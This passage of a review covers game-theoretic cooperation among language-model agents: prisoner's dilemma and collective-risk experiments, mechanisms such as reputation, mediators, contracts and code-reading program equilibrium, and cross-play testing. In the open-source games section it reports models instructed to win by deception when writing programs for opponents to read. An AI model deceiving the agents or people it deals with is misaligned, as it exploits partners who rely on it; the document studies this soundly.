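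The models also differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, which fits at least the final step of the reasoning about known endings. GPT-4 did not adjust in this way in Akata and colleagues' tests.

Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that such models have learned to value cooperation for its own sake. But a model that kept playing near-tit-for-tat, without treating the last round as special, would cooperate at the same rate if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by announcing a single round with a partner that has no history.

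Some newer models often cooperate even when their partner changes every round. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told openly available models that they would face a different partner each round. Several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people in the equivalent experiment.

Cooperation is harder when agents share a resource. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test whether language-model agents can sustain a common resource, the agents tended to overuse it. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) found a similar weakness in 41 newer open models, using a simpler game in which the resource doesn't regrow. Ten players can each take up to 10 units from a pool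 of 100, and the game triples whatever is left and divides it equally. Each player gets 30 if nobody takes anything and 10 if everybody takes the maximum. But a player gains 1 by taking a unit and loses only 0.3 from its share of the remainder. Play came close to the group's optimum in 0.5% of cases, compared with 64% in a game where players had to match each other's effort and none could gain by reducing its effort alone.

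### A test with collective risk

None of these experiments shows whether a cooperative model is responding to the payoffs or following a habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed a game to find out, which they describe in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability *p*.

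The fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). So the group does best by contributing the fair share if *p* is above ½ and nothing if it is below. At *p* = 0 there is no risk, so players gain nothing by contributing.

The researchers first filled all six places with copies of the same model. They did this with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All except Grok contributed about the fair share at every positive level of risk. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%.

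A very cautious player might pay 20 even at low risk, because it would rather keep 20 for certain. Caution can't justify paying when *p* is zero, yet only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped paying. The researchers then removed moral language such as "must" and "disaster" from the prompt. In another version, they also told each model that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions out of 40.

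| | *p* = 0, original prompt | *p* = 0, neutral words | *p* = 0, selfish goal | *p* = 0.1, selfish goal | *p* = 0.9, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
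| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Neutral wording made little difference. The selfish goal stopped most of the pointless contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little when the risk was low and the fair share when it was high.

Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 reached the target in every game, but Gemini lost 21% of the payoff it could have had and Grok lost 80%, mostly by paying into a pool that was already full. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups almost always fell short. This looks like free-riding, but it lowers the player's own expected payoff. If the other five players pay their full share, a player who skips the last payment saves 2 units and leaves the pool at 118, 2 short of the target. With a 90% risk of losing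 whatever is left, that player expects to keep 2.2 units instead of 20.

One such player could also cause a group of reliable partners to miss the target. Five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite playing with one Qwen3-235B reached it in 11 of 30 games. Groups whose other members paid more than their share could make up the shortfall.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users copied whichever model earned more. Within any one group, the player who contributes least earns most, because everyone faces the same catastrophe. Imitation favoured Qwen3-235B when the population was a single group of six, but it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk when a population of 30 formed groups at random. This is probably because, in the larger population, a model that makes groups fail is in more of the failed groups than its rivals are.

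The study covers only one game, played in English ten times per condition, and it uses models that companies might run in large numbers rather than the most capable ones. The prompt also didn't show the pool's running total, so some of the overpaying may be due to arithmetic errors.

### Checking what a choice means

A model has probably read thousands of pages about the prisoner's dilemma, and labelling the options with neutral letters doesn't hide the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that most of those pages use. A researcher can test whether the model is repeating a memorised answer by keeping the story and changing the payoffs until the right answer changes. In the restaurant game, where T is 4 and S is 0, setting both to 2 makes booking one table the better choice whatever the other assistant does. A model that still books everything is not working from the payoffs. Akata and colleagues did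 something similar when they gradually changed which place GPT-4 should prefer in Bach or Stravinsky. GPT-4 switched to the new favourite, so it was at least using the payoffs.

A model may also misread the game. Fontana and colleagues checked for this by asking their models for the possible payoffs, past moves and current totals. Llama2 had trouble adding up the scores until the prompt included the totals.

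The order of the options alone can produce a false result. Akata and colleagues excluded several small open models because the models chose whichever option came first more than 95% of the time. If cooperation had always come first, those models would have appeared to cooperate almost every time. Shuffling the order and the labels exposes this bias, but rewording the whole prompt is a stronger test. One rewording cut Grok 4.20's average contribution in the collective-risk game from 35 to 21. Deleting two hints about splitting the cost equally raised Qwen3-235B's average from 18 to 35.

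Telling a model to maximise points changes what the experiment measures. If the model then defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the result is evidence that it can understand the game and follow instructions, rather than evidence of its own tendencies. Researchers can check the instruction's effect by running the same game with no goal, a selfish goal and a shared goal. Huynh and colleagues tried only the first two, so they can't tell whether the models changed their play because the goal was clear or because it was selfish.

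Small samples are an easier problem to spot. If a model succeeds in ten games out of ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 successes out of 100, the upper limit falls to 3%. Affonso ran only one game per combination, so each result is weak evidence about that combination, though averages over many combinations are more informative.

The reasons a model gives for a move are weaker evidence than they seem. Fontana and colleagues point out that an explanation requested afterwards may only be a justification after the fact. In the collective-risk game, three of the models mostly gave the right answer when asked which strategy paid better at a given risk, but they contributed about the same amount regardless of the risk. A researcher can test a stated reason by removing what it refers to and seeing whether the behavior changes. Gemini 3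 Pro's explanations often mentioned trust and reputation, which are worth nothing after the last round, and its cooperation disappeared in that round, which supports those explanations.

### Prompts that encourage cooperation

Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of altruistic, selfish and competitive attitudes and had it play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model's play reflected the descriptions only to some extent, according to a summary in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*.

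Prompting models to consider the other players may improve cooperation more than prompting them to think in general. Kumar and colleagues scored play from 0 (best for the group) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium). Asking models to consider what others believed and intended lowered the score by 0.035, while asking them to reason step by step had no effect. The improvement is reliable but small, and much smaller than the differences between games.

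Owners have reason to opt out, as they do with agents trained to value their partner's payoff, and Ada could delete the sentence. A prompt is more useful when it corrects a mistake that also hurts the agent's owner. The prediction step corrected such a mistake for GPT-4 in Bach or Stravinsky, so Ada would have a selfish reason to keep it.

### Explaining the drop in cooperation

Cooperation has fallen in some model lines and risen in others, so there may be no single cause. One possible cause is better strategic reasoning, since a model that understands a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can see that defecting gives it a higher payoff. Gemini 3 Pro's last round shows this kind of reasoning. But comparisons between versions of the same model provide little support for this explanation. In Affonso's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended thinking and 26.5% with it,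 and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point. Kumar and colleagues found no average difference between thinking and ordinary models, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Reasoning may still increase free-riding in particular games, as the 2025 studies reported.

Differences in training fit more of the evidence. Under the same prompts, successive small models from OpenAI became less cooperative while Google's became more cooperative, though both lines were presumably becoming more capable. Affonso attributes the pattern to how each developer trains its models to behave. This is plausible, but successive models also differ in size, data and much else, and outsiders can't tell which change mattered.

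Differences in prompts probably explain much of the disagreement between experiments, though they can't explain why models differ within one experiment. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points and saw uniform defection. Gao and Raffo reproduced the conditions of human experiments and saw too much cooperation. In Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk game, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 20.9 units to 0.3 when the prompt stated a goal.

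A developer could separate the three explanations by saving a model before and after its reasoning training, and again after the training that shapes its manners and values. Each version would play the same games under each stated goal, including one-shot games and games with a partner that reciprocates. Better reasoning should reduce cooperation only where defecting raises the model's score. If a model also starts defecting against a reliable reciprocator in a long game, where defecting lowers its score, the cause is more likely a habit from training.

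## Changing the rules of the game

Training and prompting change the assistants but not the restaurant game, so an owner can often still gain by switching to a more selfish assistant. A cooperation mechanism changes the rules so that self-interested players can reach a cooperative outcome in equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues also require that players remain free to act as they would in the original game, and that the mechanism add no outside payoffs, such as a subsidy for cooperating.

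Talking before booking, publicly committing to a move and following a third party's recommendation are not enough, because booking everything remains the dominant action. To work, a mechanism has to change the payoff an assistant can expect from booking everything.

### Reputation

In a repeated game, Ben's assistant can punish Ada's only if the two keep meeting. Suppose the town has many assistants, and each one is paired with a random partner every Saturday. If the new partner can see an assistant's record, it can punish that assistant for how it treated others.

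Suppose that a single defection on a cooperative partner ruins an assistant's record for good, and that any later partner who sees the record defects. If each later partner sees it with probability *r*, the offender averages 4 − 3*r* per round from then on, where it could have had 3. It gains 1 point at once and loses 3*r* − 1 in every later round, so defecting does not pay if

δ(3*r* − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

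When every partner sees the record, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/3, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation. When δ is 0.8, the record must reach at least 5 in 12 partners. An assistant that can register under a new name after each offence reduces *r* to zero, so reputation works only if identities are hard to replace.

Partners also have to read the record correctly. Suppose Ben's assistant defects on Ada's, which had cooperated. The next week, Cara's assistant defects on Ben's to punish it. The week after that, Cara's assistant meets Dev's with that defection on its record.

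If Dev's assistant looks only at the last move by Cara's, it will defect on Cara's, and its own record will then look bad to its next partner, so one offence starts a chain of punishments. Cara's assistant can also foresee being punished. Punishing Ben's assistant earns it 1 extra point now but loses it 3 points the following week, so it does better to let the offence pass whenever δ is above 1/3. If every assistant reasons this way, none of them punishes, and an assistant loses nothing by defecting.

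In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden described a better rule, called standing. An assistant loses its good standing only if it defects on a partner in good standing. Cara's assistant defected on an offender, so it keeps its good standing, and Dev's assistant should cooperate with it. But to apply the rule, Dev's assistant has to know what Ben's assistant did before it met Cara's, and whether Ben's earlier partner deserved it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium when records contain this whole chain of past games and δ is high enough. When records show only the partner's own past games, they prove the weaker result that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, in which carrying out a punishment may not be worthwhile.

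### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who asks it to. Suppose the town's booking platform offers to make the Saturday bookings under a rule it publishes in advance. Each assistant can delegate to the platform or book for itself. If both delegate, the platform books one table for each. If only one delegates, it books everything for that one. Ada's payoffs are as follows.

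| | Ben's books one table | Ben's books everything | Ben's delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada's books one table** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ada's books everything** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Ada's delegates** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating scores the same as booking everything if Ben's assistant books for itself, and 2 points more if Ben's assistant also delegates. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than another action and sometimes better. If both assistants delegate, each gets 3 points.

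The result depends on how the platform treats a lone delegator. If the platform booked only one table for Ada's assistant, Ben's assistant could book everything and get 4 while Ada's got 0. It would then no longer be an equilibrium for both to delegate.

Because delegating is only weakly dominant, the old outcome is still possible. If Ada's assistant expects Ben's to book everything, it gets 1 whether or not it delegates, so the platform's offer could go unused. In the trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, no mediator can make delegating even weakly dominant, but a well-designed one can make it an equilibrium.

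### Contracts

A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose both assistants sign an agreement that if only one of them books everything, that assistant pays the other 2 points.

| | Ben's books one table | Ben's books everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's books one table** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Ada's books everything** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the other assistant cooperates, Ada's assistant now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If the other defects, it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and when both assistants cooperate, neither pays. Any payment above 1 would work, because it only has to exceed both greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium once the contract is in force, but both assistants must first sign it, and an assistant that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing.

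Requiring both signatures is useful. Suppose each assistant could instead make binding promises on its own, such as paying the other 2 points for booking one table. If both made that promise, the payoffs would be the same as in the payoff table. But the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that such one-sided promises can fail, because a player may gain by promising something else.

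The common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show how. Suppose each assistant promises 2.5 for the other's cooperation, which makes cooperation dominant and gives each a payoff of 3. Ada's assistant could replace its promise with two others:

- It will return whatever Ben's pays it for cooperating, which cancels Ben's promise.
- It will pay Ben's 1.1 if Ben's cooperates while Ada's defects.

Ada's assistant now does better by defecting whatever Ben's does. Ben's assistant then does best by cooperating, which gets it 1.1 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Ada's assistant gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9, so it has a reason to abandon the original promise, and Ben's has the same reason. In the restaurant game this trick would yield only 2.9, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. A contract that needs both signatures prevents it, since neither side can rewrite the terms alone.

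In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani (2024) studied a version in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or refuse. Tewolde and colleagues point out that some contracts of this kind rule out every equilibrium with less than the maximum joint payoff, but can divide the gains very unequally.

The restaurant game shows where the inequality comes from. Suppose only Ada's assistant may propose a contract. Ben's assistant gets 1 without a contract, so it should accept anything better. Ada's assistant can propose the contract above with a signing fee of 1.9, which Ben's assistant pays. The fee doesn't affect what either assistant does afterwards, so both book one table, and Ada's assistant ends up with 4.9 and Ben's with 1.1.

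In experiments on five games, which go back to *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), contracts helped selfish reinforcement learners cooperate. The researchers designed the possible contracts by hand, which is easy for a payoff table with two actions. But in a world like Cleanup, someone first has to decide what counts as cleaning the river and how much an agent should get for it.

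### Programs that read each other's code

Mutual transparency can produce cooperation without payments or future meetings. Suppose each owner submits a program to do the booking, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. Ada's program books one table if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise books everything. If Ben submits the same program, both owners get 3. If he submits any other, he gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by changing programs alone, even though the game takes place only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium.

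Ada's rule is fragile because renaming a variable would make two equally cooperative programs defect on each other. A program could instead run the other one to determine what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld's solution is to let the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. Two such programs always cooperate, because every chain of simulations eventually ends in outright cooperation and each level copies the one below. Suppose Ben submits a program that cooperates with probability *q* when it faces Ada's. With ε at 0.1, Ada's cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9*q*, so Ben's average payoff is

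1 + 3(0.1 + 0.9*q*) − *q* = 1.3 + 1.7*q*.

This is highest when Ben's program always cooperates. In general, cooperating is the better choice as long as 3(1 − ε) is above 1, so ε must be below 2/3. The same limit applies to forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat, which has the same structure but copies a real move instead of a simulated one.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced simulation with proof in 2014. Their program cooperates if it can prove from the other program's source code that the other will cooperate with it. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that two such programs will cooperate. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and X will be true. Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove that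 the provability of X implies X, it can also prove X itself. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

Programs may not need to see each other's full code to cooperate. In later work by Oesterheld and co-authors, agents observe only how similar they are to each other, and cooperate if they are similar enough. Suppose Ada's assistant switches to defection, and with probability *d* this makes it look different enough that Ben's defects too. Ada's then averages 4 − 3*d*, compared with 3 for staying cooperative, so the measure must detect at least a third of such switches to remove the incentive to defect. Defecting then causes a worse result because Ben's assistant responds to what it observes, so cooperation doesn't depend on the argument that identical copies choose alike, which decision theorists disagree about.

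### Can language models use this transparency?

Until recently, work on program equilibrium was almost entirely theoretical. In one of the few earlier experiments (Hutter, 2020), reinforcement learners failed to settle on cooperation even though they could see each other's policies. Language models can read and write code, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether this helps. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), developed at the same time, also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs, and credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with being first.

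The researchers first showed each model the code of one of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked it to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced almost every name with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising labels. Strategies that used random numbers were harder to predict.

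A reader that errs 12% of the time could be accurate enough for the restaurant game. If errors were equally common in both directions, two programs that cooperate only when they judge the other cooperative would average 2.76 each, while a defector would average 1.36 against such a program. But the test strategies came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

In the next experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for each other to read. In each of a match's ten stages, both models submitted a program, and the programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game. While running, a program could inspect its opponent's current code, and the models could study the code from the previous stage before writing new versions. Some models had the goal of maximising their score, others of maximising it cooperatively, and others of maximising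 it with deception where that helped.

The deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative ones were only moderately exploited. However, the programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they grew simpler and became variants of tit-for-tat. The models still reacted to each other between stages, but much of the cooperation within a game probably came from repetition. A cleaner test of program equilibrium would use a single round, where there are no earlier moves for tit-for-tat to copy.

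Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics, in which types that score higher become more common, and found that readable code did not guarantee that cooperation would win. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

### CoopEval's comparison of four mechanisms

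Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in CoopEval, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They first proved that all four can work in principle. Their version of the folk theorem, discussed earlier for repetition, also covers mediators, contracts and reputation with full records.

The proofs all use a threat similar to permanent retaliation, in which everyone returns to the original equilibrium if any player departs from the cooperative plan. With a mediator, a player departs by refusing to delegate. With a contract, the players return to the original equilibrium if anyone refuses to sign, and once everyone has signed, the payments outweigh any gain from defecting.

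Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the researchers had to run the games to see which outcome language models would reach.

The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the trust game. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every possible line-up played three times, except under reputation, where partners changed each round. In total, the agents made more than 50,000 decisions.

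For repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and models saw the last three rounds. One form of reputation showed only a partner's own recent games, while the other also showed what that partner's opponents had done before. For mediators and contracts, every model proposed a design, then all of them voted and played under the winning design. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The figures for single games are the published payoffs converted to this scale.

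| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's games only** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| **Reputation, longer chain** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
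| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated often. It did so about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its unit in about 80% of cases. The newer models' explanations rarely mentioned trust or the common good. When these models cooperated under a mechanism, they mostly justified it by their own payoff, which is how the mechanisms are meant to work.

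Contracts have the highest average, but their lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game. Across the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediators 0.77. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not delegate to mediators reliably, and in a group of three a single refusal can end cooperation. Models signed the winning contracts more readily than they delegated to mediators. They were also good at designing contracts, and 94% of those they proposed in the public goods game made contributing at least weakly dominant. A weak proposal did little harm as long as another model offered a good one for the group to choose.

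The average also doesn't show which models benefited. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These results show that a model can sign a contract that helps the group but leaves its owner worse off, although the averages varied widely between the three repeats.

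Reputation did worst, and knowing more about partners' histories made it slightly worse. Models defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last game. At those rates, they could rarely have spared an agent that had defected only to punish an offender, although the longer records were meant to help them make that distinction. Those records may have been hard to read, since the prompt presented them as nested lists of games. In extra tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also tended to work better when δ was lower, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

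Yet reputation nearly solved a stag hunt that the researchers ran as a check. Models averaged 4.96 out of 5 with the shorter records, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism and 4.33 with contracts. A good record may provide the reassurance a stag hunt requires. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had trouble using contracts in this game. A designer who picked contracts for their overall average would therefore have picked the weaker mechanism for this problem of trust.

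The last column of the table shows what happens if users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. The six models start with equal shares, and the simulation runs for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models disappear and payoffs fall. With repetition, mediators or contracts, models that fail to cooperate lose users, and payoffs rise almost to the maximum. This is the best evidence in the study for changing rules instead of agents, because it shows that these mechanisms can make competition between selfish owners favour cooperation. But the simulation only selects among the six models, so it cannot produce a new agent built to exploit flaws in a mediator's rule. The researchers leave agents with special training or extra software to later work.

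Three repeats are also too few to say much about any particular pair of models, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. The averages over many line-ups are more reliable, though they rest on only four games. The gap between having no mechanism and having a mediator or contract is large enough to trust, but the results don't reliably show which of those two works better. The games were small, and perfect enforcement was built into the experiment, so the models didn't have to provide it.

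### Who would run the mechanisms?

In CoopEval, a program transferred the points, carried out the mediator's rule and kept every record. Outside the laboratory, a company, an authority or shared software has to do this work, and the tasks involved differ for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What somebody has to provide | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Reputation** | lasting identities and records that show the context of each move | agents change names or file false reports |
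| **Mediator** | a public rule and control over the delegated moves | the operator departs from the rule |
| **Contract** | a way to observe actions and collect payments | violations go unnoticed or the offender can't pay |
| **Shared code** | proof that the published program is the one that runs | an agent publishes one program and uses another |

For Ada and Ben, the obvious enforcer is the booking platform. It can track how many tables each assistant has booked, and it could collect a deposit from both before bookings open. The deposit solves the problem of the broken promise, because an assistant that books everything has already handed over the money it will owe.

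Detecting violations is harder. If the platform notices a lone defector with probability *d* and the contract sets a payment of *x*, the expected payment *dx* must exceed 1 to deter defection. A payment of 2 works only if the platform catches more than half of all violations. If Ada's assistant can also book by telephone or through a rival platform, *d* might fall to a quarter, and the payment would have to be above 4, the entire payoff from a successful defection. Owners might reasonably refuse to deposit that much, especially if the platform sometimes accuses the wrong assistant.

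Courts could enforce larger agreements between the owners themselves. They are too slow and expensive for a dispute over a dinner table, though the possibility of a lawsuit might deter a platform from cheating. Compensation also requires a payment that the victim values. Tewolde and colleagues note that payoffs often can't be transferred, for instance when somebody is emotionally attached to an item. Ben, for example, may not accept a few pounds in place of a birthday dinner.

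A mediator removes the need for payments, but it gives its operator more power. Drivers who follow a navigation system already delegate their choice of route, and the system can coordinate them only if enough of them do. A booking platform that acts for both Ada and Ben could steer them towards restaurants that pay it a higher commission. Publishing the platform's rule helps only if somebody can check that the platform follows it. An independent auditor could check the booking logs, and the assistants could stop delegating if the auditor found violations.

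Sharing code seems to remove the need for a third party, but Ben still needs to know that Ada's assistant will run the program she showed him. The platform could solve this by running both programs itself. If the assistant is a language model, reading its weights would tell Ben very little about what it will do. The model would have to write a short program and let that program decide, as in the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. They suggest that such programs could be inspected and even have properties formally proved, but they did not attempt any proofs. Their models also had full access to each other's code, which competing companies may not want to reveal.

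Whoever runs the mechanism also has to decide which agreements to enforce. The booking platform could use much the same software to hold deposits for two assistants that agree to leave tables for each other or for two restaurants that agree to keep their prices high.

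## Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Ada's and Ben's assistants may come from different companies and meet for the first time when they compete for a table. Most training experiments use self-play, in which agents play copies of themselves or the partners they trained with. A high score in self-play shows that the agents have learned to work with each other. Researchers test whether they can work with other agents through cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately.

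### Private conventions

Suppose two agents each show one of ten coloured signals, and both get 1 point if the colours match. A pair that learns together will settle on some colour, say red, and score 1 every time. Another pair may settle on green and score just as well. If each colour is equally likely to become a pair's convention, agents from different pairs will match one time in ten on average. Agents therefore average 1 point with their training partners (self-play) and 0.1 with agents from other pairs (cross-play), and further training with the same partner does not narrow the gap.

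In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem with a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. Self-play agents cooked well together but much worse with people. Agents that had practised with a model of human play did better with human partners.

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner at the first meeting. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied it using the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The best possible score is 25. Agents averaged about 24 with their training partners, but about 2.5 with agents from other training runs.

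Their remedy, other-play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In each training game, the program shuffles the interchangeable labels for one of the two agents, so a convention like "always show red" usually fails. Suppose one of the ten signals is black and a match on it scores 0.9 instead of 1. In self-play, a pair has no reason to prefer black. Under other-play, picking one of the other nine colours scores 1/9 on average, about 0.11, while black scores 0.9 because the shuffling leaves it unchanged, so agents from separate runs all choose black. In Hanabi, where the card colours are interchangeable, other-play raised the cross-play score to about 15, and to about 22 when the agents also practised predicting their own cards.

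Other-play requires the designer to know which labels are interchangeable, and nobody can list these for an ordinary conversation. A second remedy is to vary the training partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a set of Overcooked agents separately and saved copies from early, middle and late in training, so the copies differed in skill as well as habits. They then trained a new agent to work with all the copies. Du and colleagues describe a related approach, in which an agent uses each new partner's past actions to classify it as a known type, then switches to a policy that suits that type. They consider it a core challenge to expose agents to enough different behaviour during training.

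More recently, researchers have questioned what the Overcooked results measured. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler and colleagues (2025) traced many of the failures to unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. A stranger leads the agent into parts of the game it never saw in training, where it doesn't know what to do. Their new version of the game includes kitchens in which the cooks need to communicate. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single partner across a huge number of generated kitchens. These agents worked with new partners, including people, better than agents trained with competing methods. Varied surroundings may therefore provide some of the benefit that researchers had expected from varied partners.

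These are all common-interest games, in which an unfamiliar partner may be confusing but has no reason to cheat. Du and colleagues point out that in a mixed-motive game, an agent has to cooperate with partners that reciprocate and resist those that try to exploit it. Conventions still matter in such games. Stastny and colleagues found that bargaining agents often failed to agree when they had learned different ideas of fairness.

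### A test procedure

A researcher who wants to know how an agent will treat strangers can test it in five steps.

1. **Pair agents from separate training runs.** Agents within a run are a poor substitute, especially if they share one neural network. Guo and colleagues note that giving each agent its own network is slower but keeps the agents from converging on uniform conventions.
2. **Hold some partners back.** The developer should not see these partners, or tune anything against them, before the final test.
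3. **Add a selfish partner and an unconditionally kind one.** The selfish partner reveals how much the agent loses to a defector. The kind one reveals whether the agent takes advantage of partners that never retaliate.
4. **Freeze the agent and train a new one against it.** A trained opponent can find weaknesses that a scripted one misses, such as GPT-OSS-120B's willingness to accept false claims about the rules.
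5. **Let successful agents spread.** Replicator dynamics can show whether the agent still does well once its weaker partners have disappeared.

The results call for more than one measure. Collective return is the sum of all the players' payoffs. Equality measures how evenly the players share that total:

equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σᵢ *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff and *N* is the number of players. It is 1 if everyone gets the same. For payoffs of 4 and 0 it is ½, the lowest possible value for two players when no payoff is negative. With *N* players the minimum is 1/*N*, so scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

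Sustainability is the average time step at which players collect their rewards. A group that harvests steadily for 1,000 steps scores about 500, while one that strips the orchard in the first 100 steps scores about 50. Exploitability, as used here, is how far a partner can push an agent's payoff below the amount the agent could have guaranteed itself. In the restaurant game, that amount is 1 point a round. Mutual defection in that game has perfect equality and no exploitability, so these two measures mean little unless they are read alongside collective return.

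Average payoffs can hide how exploitable an agent is. Suppose three agents play the restaurant game for ten rounds. One always cooperates, one plays tit-for-tat, and one plays suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Each row gives an agent's average payoff per round with each partner, including a copy of itself. The last column adds a partner that always defects.

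| Agent | With always cooperate | With tit-for-tat | With suspicious tit-for-tat | Average of the three | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.90 | 0.0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.67 | 0.9 |
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.03 | 1.0 |

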